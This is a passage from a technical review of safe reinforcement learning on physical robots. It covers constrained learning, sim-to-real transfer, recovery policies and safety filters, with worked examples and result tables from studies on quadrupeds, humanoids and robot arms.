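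Comparing methods on rare damage takes far more data. Suppose one method has a 5 percent chance of breaking the robot in each run and another has a 10 percent chance. A laboratory would need about 435 runs with each to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. At 1.5 hours per run, that is about 650 hours for each method.

It is also unclear how much of the safety came from the constraint. Ha and colleagues tested the multiplier's effect on falls only in simulation, and the physical Minitaur had its scheduler, filter and protective box in every run. The arm's speed limit alone could explain why it had no serious accidents. An experiment that removed only the constraint and kept all the other protection would isolate the constraint's effect, but it might destroy the robot.

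Unreported failures could make the published record look better than it should. A project that breaks its only robot early may never lead to a paper. A successful run may also follow several attempts with other settings, and the falls in those attempts wear out the same motors. The four studies show that constrained learning on hardware is possible under favourable conditions, but they cannot provide a typical accident rate.

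### Training in simulation and deploying the result

A more common approach is to train under constraints in a simulator and then run the finished policy on the robot, as Mestres and colleagues did with their humanoid and drone. The transient violations then happen only in simulation. The policy is also fixed before it reaches the robot, which makes the 300-episode test for a fall rate below 1 percent practical.

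This freedom lets designers use constraints that would be impractical to learn on hardware. *Constraints as Rewards* (2025) removes the reward function and expresses the whole task as constraints. An untrained robot violates such constraints from the start because it cannot yet do the task. The paper's Lagrangian method, QRSAC-Lagrangian, trained a policy that makes Tachyon 3, a robot with six wheels on telescopic legs, stand up without damaging itself. The policy worked on the real robot as it had in simulation.

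*Latent Conditioned Loco-Manipulation Using Motion Priors* (2025) uses random termination instead of penalties, as does *CaT* ("constraints as terminations", 2024). When the robot breaks a limit, the algorithm may cut off all its future reward. If the expected future reward is 100 units and the probability of a cut-off is 0.05, a violation reduces expected reward by 5 units. Because the loss grows with expected reward, designers do not have to tune a penalty to the reward's size. But a policy early in training, with an expected reward of only 2 units, loses just 0.1, so the method discourages violations least when the policy is worst, though this does no damage in a simulator.

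Trained policies can satisfy hard constraints reliably. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) reports no hard-constraint violations in 5,000 evaluation episodes on simple terrain. With 95 percent confidence, the chance of such a violation under those conditions is therefore below 0.06 percent per episode. The robot exceeded its soft constraints 11.58 percent of the time, most often the limit on base speed.

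Training a policy without the soft constraints raised the share of time above the knee torque limit from 0.006 to 13.92 percent, and the share outside the joint position limits from 6.45 to 38.60 percent. The constraints therefore changed what the robot learned, although these figures describe its behaviour after training.

### From simulated limits to real forces

Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *PPO-EAL*, tested whether constraints learned in simulation make a real arm gentler. Their algorithm combines PPO with the squared penalty of the augmented Lagrangian methods described earlier. A second version also changes the multiplier update to

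λ ← max(0, λ + α(J_C − d) + k(J_C − J_C,prev))

where k is a constant and J_C,prev is the previous cost. They describe the last term as a derivative correction, but its effects add up. If the cost rises from 10 to 14 and then to 17, the two updates add 4k and 3k to λ, for a total of 7k. This is k times the overall rise in cost. As long as λ stays above zero, the new term therefore works like the proportional control that Stooke and colleagues used to reduce oscillation.

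In simulation, the cost was the share of steps on which the robot exceeded a physical limit. For the ANYmal-C quadruped, the torque limit was 75 newton-metres, a little below the robot's maximum of 80. The budget allowed violations on 0.005 percent of steps. Across five seeds, the torque violation rate late in training averaged 0.0042 percent with the extra term and 0.0084 percent without it.

Individual runs differed from these averages. With the extra term, only two of the five seeds clearly met the budgets for joint position, speed and torque, and a third came close. PPO-Lagrangian also met all three in the main comparison, which used a single seed, and earned only slightly less reward.

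The real arm had to fit a gear onto a shaft, using the trained policy without further training on hardware. During training, the constraint allowed the contact force to exceed 15 newtons on at most 0.2 percent of steps. PPO-EAL succeeded in 16 of 20 real attempts (95 percent confidence interval 56 to 94 percent) and unconstrained PPO in 6 of 20 (12 to 54 percent), so the improvement is probably real but its size is uncertain. When the shaft was outside the area used in training, PPO-EAL still succeeded about 80 percent of the time, while PPO failed in all 20 attempts.

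In successful attempts, the peak force averaged 53 newtons with PPO, 29 with PPO-EAL and 22 with the version that has the extra term. All three averages are above 15 newtons, but this does not necessarily violate the constraint, which limits how often the force exceeds 15 newtons and not how high it goes. In a nine-second attempt at 50 commands per second, 0.2 percent of the steps is about one step. A designer who wants to protect a fragile gear would have to limit the peak force.

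The force measurements exclude failed attempts, in which a jammed gear might have produced the largest forces. PPO-Lagrangian was not run on the real arm either, so the experiment cannot show whether the squared penalty works better there than an ordinary multiplier. It does support training with a force constraint rather than without one.

### Correcting only the actions that approach a limit

*Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Magliano, Liu and colleagues, 2026) changes the robot's actions rather than the multiplier. It builds on ATACOM, a safety layer that uses equations for the robot's motion and its limits to correct each action before the robot carries it out. Near a limit, the original layer shrinks the part of the action that points across the boundary, even when the robot is moving away, so an arm near the edge of a table has trouble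 getting back to the middle.

The new version first compensates for any movement that would happen without an action. It then calculates how fast the proposed action u would change the constraint value, which is negative inside the safe region:

rate of change = J·G·u

G describes how the action affects the robot's state, and J describes how the constraint value changes with that state. If the rate is positive, the robot is moving toward the limit and the layer corrects the action. If it is negative, the layer ignores that constraint. With a perfect model, this keeps the original version's safety guarantee, because the layer stops correcting only actions that lead away from a limit.

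Magliano and colleagues trained simulated robots to play air hockey and a simulated quadrotor to fly around an obstacle, using 15 seeds per experiment. The directional version usually learned faster than the original, and its constraint violations were generally similar or lower, except in the first part of training. Faster arm movements caused small violations because the model did not include the motor torques or the low-level controller.

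Both exceptions would matter on hardware, where early violations have real consequences and the motors never match the model exactly. The original ATACOM has been used to fine-tune policies on a real air-hockey robot, but learning from scratch on such a robot is left to future work.

### Learning again after deployment

A policy trained in simulation can exceed its constraint limit on a physical robot even if it is no longer being updated. The best policy that satisfies the constraint in simulation is usually right at the limit, so it will exceed the limit if the real robot falls more often. For example, if the policy falls in 1 percent of simulated episodes, exactly its limit, and the laboratory floor doubles that risk, the robot will fall an average of ten times in 500 episodes instead of five.

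A tighter budget during training leaves some room for this difference. Another option is to add cost where the simulation is unreliable. Wendl and colleagues did this for the starting policies in their simulated transfer tests by varying the simulator's physical parameters and raising the cost where the resulting predictions disagreed.

If the robot continues to learn on hardware, transient violations can return, because the best multiplier for the simulator may be wrong for the real robot. In the earlier example of the robot with two gaits, the fast gait earns 50 more units of reward than the careful one in simulation and has ten falls per episode, so λ settles at 5. If the fast gait has only five falls per episode on the real floor, the penalty for those falls at λ = 5 is only 25 units, less than the 50 units gained. The robot therefore runs fast in every episode and exceeds its budget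 of two falls by three.

With a step size of 0.05, λ rises by 0.15 per update and takes 34 updates to pass 10, the value at which the careful gait becomes worthwhile. At 30 episodes per update, the robot falls 5,100 times in that time, even though the fast gait is safer on the real floor than in the simulator. Starting again from λ = 0 would take 67 updates, so keeping the old multiplier halves the number of falls.

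The cost critic also has to adapt, since it learned which stances lead to falls under simulated physics. If an off-policy method keeps 1 million simulated steps in its buffer and adds 50,000 real ones, less than 5 percent of an average training batch is real data. Discarding the simulated steps removes data from the simulator's physics, but also most of the recorded falls.

The same problem can affect robot foundation models, which are large pretrained networks that turn images and instructions into actions. Constrained fine-tuning of such a model, as in SafeVLA (2025), produces new policies that may exceed the constraint limit. Fine-tuning in simulation keeps violations during fine-tuning off the physical robot, but when the fine-tuning happens on a robot, an updated policy can be unsafe even if the original model was safe.

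Wendl and colleagues studied this situation by training policies under one set of simulated dynamics and then continuing under another. The race car's first simulator, for example, ignored the interaction between tires and ground. They compared SOOPER with an earlier fallback method and with CRPO and a primal-dual method, the two they describe as the usual choices for fine-tuning such policies. All four methods started from the same cautious policy on each of five tasks. Only SOOPER stayed within budget throughout training on all five.

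These tests estimated the cost of each policy from 128 trajectories. A real robot with 20-second episodes would need 43 minutes to collect that many.

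## Adding recovery policies and safety filters during training

SOOPER's race car had a fallback policy that could take over during an episode. Other methods add a similar mechanism because a constrained learner lowers the average cost over many updates, which is too slow to prevent a particular accident. For example, if each update uses 30 episodes of 20 seconds, the multiplier λ changes once every ten minutes, while a stumble can become a fall in 0.2 seconds.

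That mechanism can be a safety filter, which checks each proposed action and replaces it if it looks unsafe. It can also be a recovery policy, which takes over when it predicts danger and steers the robot back to safe states, often over many steps. Some methods use both.

### Recovery RL

In *Recovery RL*, Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020) trained a task policy to earn reward and a separate recovery policy to reduce risk. Their method starts with recorded data that include violations. For the navigation tasks, they collected these data by repeatedly placing the robot at a random position and driving it into the nearest obstacle.

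These data train a risk critic, which estimates the discounted probability of a violation. Its training target is

c + (1 − c)·γ_risk·Q_risk(s′, a′)

where c is 1 if the current state is a violation, which ends the episode. At each step, the task policy proposes an action. If Q_risk for that action is above a threshold ε_risk, the recovery policy acts instead.

The method then stores two records of the step. The task policy's record contains the action it proposed and the reward and state that followed. The record for the risk critic and the recovery policy contains the action the robot carried out.

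The task policy and the risk critic need different training records when the task policy proposes driving into a wall and the recovery policy steers away. The task policy should learn that its proposal leads to a detour. If the risk critic were also trained on a record that pairs the proposal with the detour, it would learn that driving into a wall is safe, and the recovery policy would stop taking over.

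Thananjeyan and colleagues tested the method on six simulated tasks with ten seeds each. All methods used soft actor-critic for the task policy, and the Lagrangian baselines used the same pretrained risk critic as Recovery RL. The comparison therefore tests whether it is better to use the critic for switching policies or for penalizing a single policy. The score was

(successes + 1) / (violations + 1)

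Recovery RL scored 2 to 20 times higher than the next best method. It also scored about three times higher on a physical da Vinci surgical robot, which had to bring its tool within 2 millimetres of a target without touching obstacles. The physical test compared Recovery RL with one Lagrangian method and unconstrained learning, with three runs per method.

A robot can have a high ratio and still do a lot of damage. One with 99 successes and nine collisions scores 10, the same as one with nine successes and no collisions. The ratio also leaves out violations in the recorded data. The surgical robot's 6,000 recorded steps included 649, which a laboratory would have to add to its total even if it caused them gently and under supervision.

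On a simulated task where the robot had to lift one block without toppling others, Recovery RL performed much worse without pretraining. Freezing the critic and recovery policy during the run did far less harm. When the task policy trained on executed actions instead of its own proposals, it rarely completed the task. The method still worked well with 1,000 recorded steps instead of 20,000, which would include only about 18 violations at the original proportion.

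On the block-lifting task, at least 95 percent of the remaining violations happened while the recovery policy was already in control, so it had started too late or chosen poor actions. On the surgical robot, none did, so the critic had failed to detect the danger. That robot's settings, γ_risk = 0.55 and ε_risk = 0.05, left little time to react. Even a certain collision triggers a switch to the recovery policy only when it is at most five steps away, since 0.55^5 is just above 0.05.

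### Filters that use a critic or a model

*Learning to be Safe* (Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2020) combines a filter with a Lagrangian learner. Its method, SQRL (safety Q-functions for reinforcement learning), first trains a risk critic on an easier task where failures are acceptable. During the real task, the filter draws several actions from the policy and discards any whose predicted failure probability exceeds ε. If it discards them all, the robot takes the least risky of them.

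The policy's objective also includes the term

ν·(ε − Q_safe(s, a))

where ν is a Lagrange multiplier and Q_safe is the predicted failure probability of an action from the unfiltered policy. The term penalizes risky proposals even if the filter prevents every failure.

In simulation, a Minitaur robot first learned to walk at 0.3 metres per second and then at 0.4. While learning the faster gait, it fell about 5 percent of the time with SQRL and about three times as often with ordinary soft actor-critic. A simulated hand that had to rotate a cube dropped it least often with SQRL but performed the task better with ordinary soft actor-critic.

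The safety proof assumes an exact critic, a safe action in every safe state, and earlier data that cover every state and action in the new task. Learning to walk faster is likely to violate the last assumption, because the robot reaches stances it never reached at the lower speed.

A filter based on a control barrier function uses a model of the robot instead of examples of failure. The designer chooses a function h(s) that is positive in safe states and zero at the boundary. The filter then selects the action closest to the proposed one that satisfies

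dh/dt ≥ −κ·h

where κ sets how quickly the robot may approach the boundary. If h is the distance to a wall and κ is 2 per second, the robot may approach at 1 metre per second from half a metre away, but only at 0.2 metres per second from 10 centimetres away.

To follow this rule half a metre from the wall, the robot has to brake at 2 metres per second squared. If the floor is too slippery for that, no available action satisfies the rule and the robot can hit the wall. A valid barrier therefore has to account for what the motors and the floor allow.

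A predictive filter plans several steps ahead and allows an action only if the model predicts that a backup plan can still bring the robot to a known safe set afterwards. Otherwise, the robot follows the last plan that passed the check. The filter can work without a simple formula for the boundary, but it takes more computation and depends on predictions over a longer period.

Magliano and colleagues describe a further requirement for their safety layer, which also uses equations of motion. In most practical cases, the robot must have at least as many independent actions as active constraints. A robot with two motors may be unable to respect three limits at once.

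Filters also don't prevent every violation on real machines. In *Safe Execution of RL Policies via Acceleration-based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement*, Muraccioli, Cariou and colleagues (2026) added a barrier filter to a policy already trained with safe reinforcement learning. On a real Unitree H1 humanoid, the filter reduced constraint violations by 92 percent, from 10.04 to 0.80 per second. Because the filter ran only after training, the result doesn't show how safely the policy could have learned with it.

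### Recovery policies on legged robots

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Legged Locomotion*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) trained a real quadruped with a recovery policy that takes over when the robot leaves a range of safe heights, tilts by more than about 15 degrees, or moves or rolls sideways too fast. The recovery policy hands back control once an approximate model predicts that the policy being trained will keep the robot out of danger for the next w steps (0.016 seconds each in simulation).

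The table gives average results for a simulated quadruped that learned to walk with its feet close together.

| Method | Falls in training | Uses of recovery policy | Final reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No prediction, w = 0 | 551 | 106,280 | 1,517 |
| w = 10 | 335 | 116,155 | 1,575 |
| w = 20 | 204 | 194,198 | 1,433 |
| Recovery RL | 603 | 485,633 | 894 |

Looking further ahead reduced falls but gave the learner less control. Tightening the limits on sideways speed and roll rate from 0.5 to 0.25 reduced falls from 335 to 275 but had a larger downside, as reward dropped from 1,575 to 677.

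The real robot was a 12.7-kilogram Unitree A1. It learned an energy-efficient gait in 45 minutes and the narrow gait in 29, both from scratch and without a fall. It also practised balancing on two legs for 28 minutes, starting from a policy trained in simulation, and fell fewer than five times. The 74 minutes of gait training without a fall are consistent with a rate of up to 2.4 falls per hour at 95 percent confidence.

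Much of the safety came from the control system around the learner. The learned policy chose gait timing and foot positions, while a model-based controller calculated the motor torques. The recovery policy was a tuned version of the same controller. The lookahead took too much computation for the real robot, so the recovery policy instead kept control for one second.

Yang and colleagues also adjusted the trigger limits on the real robot using a random policy, and the reported training totals exclude that stage. During two-leg balancing, the recovery policy still controlled 67.5 percent of steps at the end, down from 82.5 percent.

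In *SafeExplorer*, Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026) compared a recovery-based method with PPO-Lagrangian and CPO on three simulated robots, using ten seeds per method. Their method, also called SafeExplorer, adds a pretrained recovery policy to PPO. Each fall had a cost of 1. PPO-Lagrangian and CPO had a budget of 0.05 falls per episode, while SafeExplorer had no budget. The last row of the table gives estimated totals that include falls during the recovery policy's training, based on the paper's adjusted comparison with PPO.

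| Method | HalfCheetah | Ant | Go1 quadruped |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 3,899 | 37,600 | 17,458 |
| CPO | 17 | 838 | 37,364 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 9 | 3,586 | 12,859 |
| SafeExplorer | 15 | 866 | 830 |
| SafeExplorer, including recovery training | about 180 | about 19,000 | about 6,200 |

With a recovery policy already available, SafeExplorer had 94 percent fewer falls than PPO-Lagrangian on Go1 and 76 percent fewer on Ant. It also earned more reward on all three robots. But when the falls needed to train the recovery policy are included, SafeExplorer had about five times as many falls as PPO-Lagrangian on Ant. A laboratory can avoid most of these additional falls on hardware by training the recovery policy in simulation or reusing an existing one, provided the policy also works on the real robot.

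A poor recovery policy can be worse than none. On Ant, 8.7 percent of interventions ended in a fall during SafeExplorer's training. PPO adaptations of Recovery RL and of Yang and colleagues' method had more than 50,000 falls there, compared with 37,600 for PPO, and earned almost no reward. On a two-legged robot, where the recovery policies were even weaker, falls rose to about three times PPO's number. Daneshmand and colleagues therefore recommend measuring how often a recovery policy succeeds before using it to train another policy.

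### How a filter changes the multiplier and the data

A filter that prevents unsafe events also removes the signal that a Lagrangian learner uses to adjust λ. Suppose the robot with two gaits has a budget of two falls per episode and has reached λ = 5. The laboratory then adds a filter that prevents all ten falls that the fast gait causes, without slowing the robot.

The measured cost is now zero, so λ drops by 0.1 per update with a step size of 0.05. After one update, λ is 4.9 and the fast gait has the higher score. After 50 updates, λ reaches zero. The robot runs fast in every episode, and the filter prevents ten falls in each one.

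If the filter then fails, λ must rise from zero again, and the robot falls the same 3,900 times as it would if training had started without a filter. Until the failure, the constrained learner met its budget only because of the filter. This is a prediction from the update rule, not an experimental result, and real filters usually slow the robot enough to discourage the policy from triggering some interventions.

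An imperfect filter can also hide the problem. If it misses one fall in ten, the fast gait averages one fall per episode, which is within the budget, so λ keeps decreasing. If a worn foot then raises the miss rate to 30 percent, the same policy averages three falls per episode and exceeds the budget. With a budget of zero, a perfect filter leaves λ unchanged because the measured excess is zero, so if λ starts at zero, it stays there.

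The cost critic has a similar problem. If it trains on proposed actions, the filter makes dangerous proposals look harmless. If it trains on executed actions, it gets no new data on blocked actions, so it cannot learn that one was safe. Its estimates for dangerous actions then depend on older data or extrapolation from similar cases.

### Teaching the policy not to rely on the filter

Training the task policy on its proposed actions lets it learn what happens when it proposes a dangerous one. But if the filter's correction does not reduce the reward, this training alone does not lead the policy to propose safer actions.

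*Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) warns that an agent trained with a filter may become dependent on it. For an off-policy learner, the paper also describes storing the corrected action as if an expert had chosen it. This gives the learner an example of a safe alternative, but the critic does not learn what would have followed the action the agent originally proposed.

PPO is on-policy, so it needs a different solution. Daneshmand and colleagues leave recovery steps out of the policy gradient but keep their effect on the total return. They also add a term that trains the policy to imitate actions only from successful recoveries. In evaluation on Ant without the recovery policy, the final policy fell 90 times and earned a reward of 3,124, while PPO fell 939 times and earned 299. On Go1, the learner still needed recovery for about 5 percent of steps during training.

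A designer can also penalize the policy for each intervention. Yang and colleagues subtracted 1 from the reward at every step controlled by the recovery policy. With the energy-efficient gait, the share of these steps dropped from 20 percent to almost zero. But a fixed penalty for interventions is as hard to set as a fixed penalty for falls.

Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021) penalize interventions more heavily in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*. When their method, SAILR, intervenes, it ends the learner's record of that episode with a reward of −1, even though a backup policy continues to control the robot. The learner therefore also loses all the reward it could have earned later in the episode.

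SAILR intervenes only if an action is riskier than the backup policy by more than a threshold η. Suppose a robot's failure probability is 40 percent under the backup policy and 38 percent after the proposed action. SAILR allows the action because it is less risky than the backup policy, whereas a fixed risk limit of 30 percent would reject it and switch to the riskier backup policy.

The method also has a guarantee for the learned policy after the filter is gone. Its discounted failure probability is at most

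risk of the backup policy + (σ + η)/(1 − γ) + ε

where σ allows for error in the risk estimate and ε is how far the policy's return is from the best possible in the penalized problem. With γ = 0.99, σ = 0 and η = 0.001, the middle term alone is 10 percent. Rewards are at most 1 per step, so the largest discounted return is 100. A policy only 1 percent of that maximum below the best return has ε = 1, and the bound gives no information.

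The filter also limits the return the learner can achieve. If the best policy would trigger the filter with a discounted probability of 5 percent, the bound allows a loss of up to 10 units of return out of 100, plus ε. This loss occurs because the filter keeps the learner from exploring some useful states.

Wagener and colleagues compared SAILR with CPO and a Lagrangian version of PPO on a simulated point robot and a two-legged HalfCheetah. SAILR had far fewer violations during training on both robots, and orders of magnitude fewer on HalfCheetah. A simple filter based on predicted height prevented every violation while HalfCheetah learned, but the final policy was consistently unsafe when run without the filter.

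The simple filter may have blocked every available action in some states, leaving the learner no acceptable alternative to learn. Policies trained with a filter that planned several steps ahead were safe without it. A training run without violations is therefore not enough to show that a laboratory can safely remove the filter.

Keeping the filter after training avoids that risk. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* proves that training and deploying with the same filter need not reduce the best achievable safe performance, as long as the filter doesn't block safe actions that the best policy needs. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) also keeps the same filter, so the policy can learn strategies that avoid unnecessary interventions.

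Fine-tuning can adapt a robot's existing policy to its safety filter. *Filter-Aware Fine-Tuning for Safe Humanoid Whole-Body Tracking* (2026) gives a humanoid's policy information about the active constraints, then trains it with the existing filter. The robot must still run the filter reliably after deployment, which requires suitable sensors and enough computing power.

### What each mechanism needs

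| Mechanism | Requirements | How it can fail | Cost in exploration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery RL | recorded violations and a working recovery policy | the critic misses danger, or recovery starts too late | the robot avoids safe actions that the critic overestimates as risky |
| SQRL | an easier task where failures are acceptable | the new task leads to unfamiliar states | the robot may avoid movements the harder task needs |
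| Yang and colleagues' method | an approximate model, trigger limits and a reliable recovery controller | the robot reaches a state from which the controller cannot recover | tight limits leave little time for learning |
| SAILR | a backup policy that is safe from the start, and an estimate of its risk | the final policy is unsafe if some states had no permitted action | the learner cannot explore beyond an intervention |
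| Barrier filter | a known boundary and an accurate model | delay, model error or conflicting limits | the robot approaches the boundary more slowly |
| Predictive filter | a model, a safe set and enough computing power | predictions are wrong or arrive too late | the robot avoids actions without a verified way back |

Two safety mechanisms add less protection if they share a critic. SQRL uses the same risk estimate to filter actions and to penalize the policy, so both can fail if the critic rates a robot's dangerous stance as safe. A trigger based directly on the robot's tilt would still work, although it might react later.

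### Whether the constrained learner still helps

A filter that covers only falls and collisions does not control costs that accumulate, such as energy use or gearbox wear. A Lagrangian or trust-region learner can handle those in the usual way.

The benefit is less clear when the learner and the filter both address the same danger. In simulated tests by Thananjeyan and colleagues, Recovery RL did better than SQRL, which combines a filter with a Lagrangian penalty. Recovery RL had no penalty on the task policy, so its policies did not have to balance reward against safety. But it also had a separate recovery policy, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the penalty.

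*FAITH* (2026) goes further in separating the two goals. It trains PPO on the task reward alone and passes the policy's actions through a learned filter. If the filter finds no safe action, it minimizes the predicted peak harm. The method ran on a real Unitree G1 humanoid, which recovered its balance after a light push while avoiding nearby boxes. The paper reports no failure rates for these demonstrations, and the method has no formal guarantee because the learned filter can make errors.

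A constrained learner can still help by reducing the number of interventions. If recovery fails 8.7 percent of the time, cutting interventions from 100 an hour to ten reduces falls from about nine an hour to about one. The learner should count interventions as a cost with a separate budget. Otherwise, a perfect filter could drive the measured cost to zero while the policy keeps proposing dangerous actions. Wagener and colleagues cite CISR, an earlier method by Turchetta and co-authors, which discourages interventions with a constrained learning algorithm.

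Like the tilts in the earlier example, interventions give λ a more frequent signal than falls do. In the simulated narrow-gait task with w = 10, the recovery policy acted about 347 times for every fall. On average, a batch of 30 episodes would contain about 256 uses of the recovery policy and less than one fall.

An intervention budget can also make the robot too cautious if the filter often blocks safe actions. Penalizing those interventions trains the policy to avoid the same actions, which leaves the critic with even less data showing that they are safe. Whether the constrained learner improves on a filter alone therefore depends on the filter's accuracy. A direct test would run ordinary PPO and PPO-Lagrangian, with interventions as its cost, behind the same filter and count both falls and interventions from the first episode.
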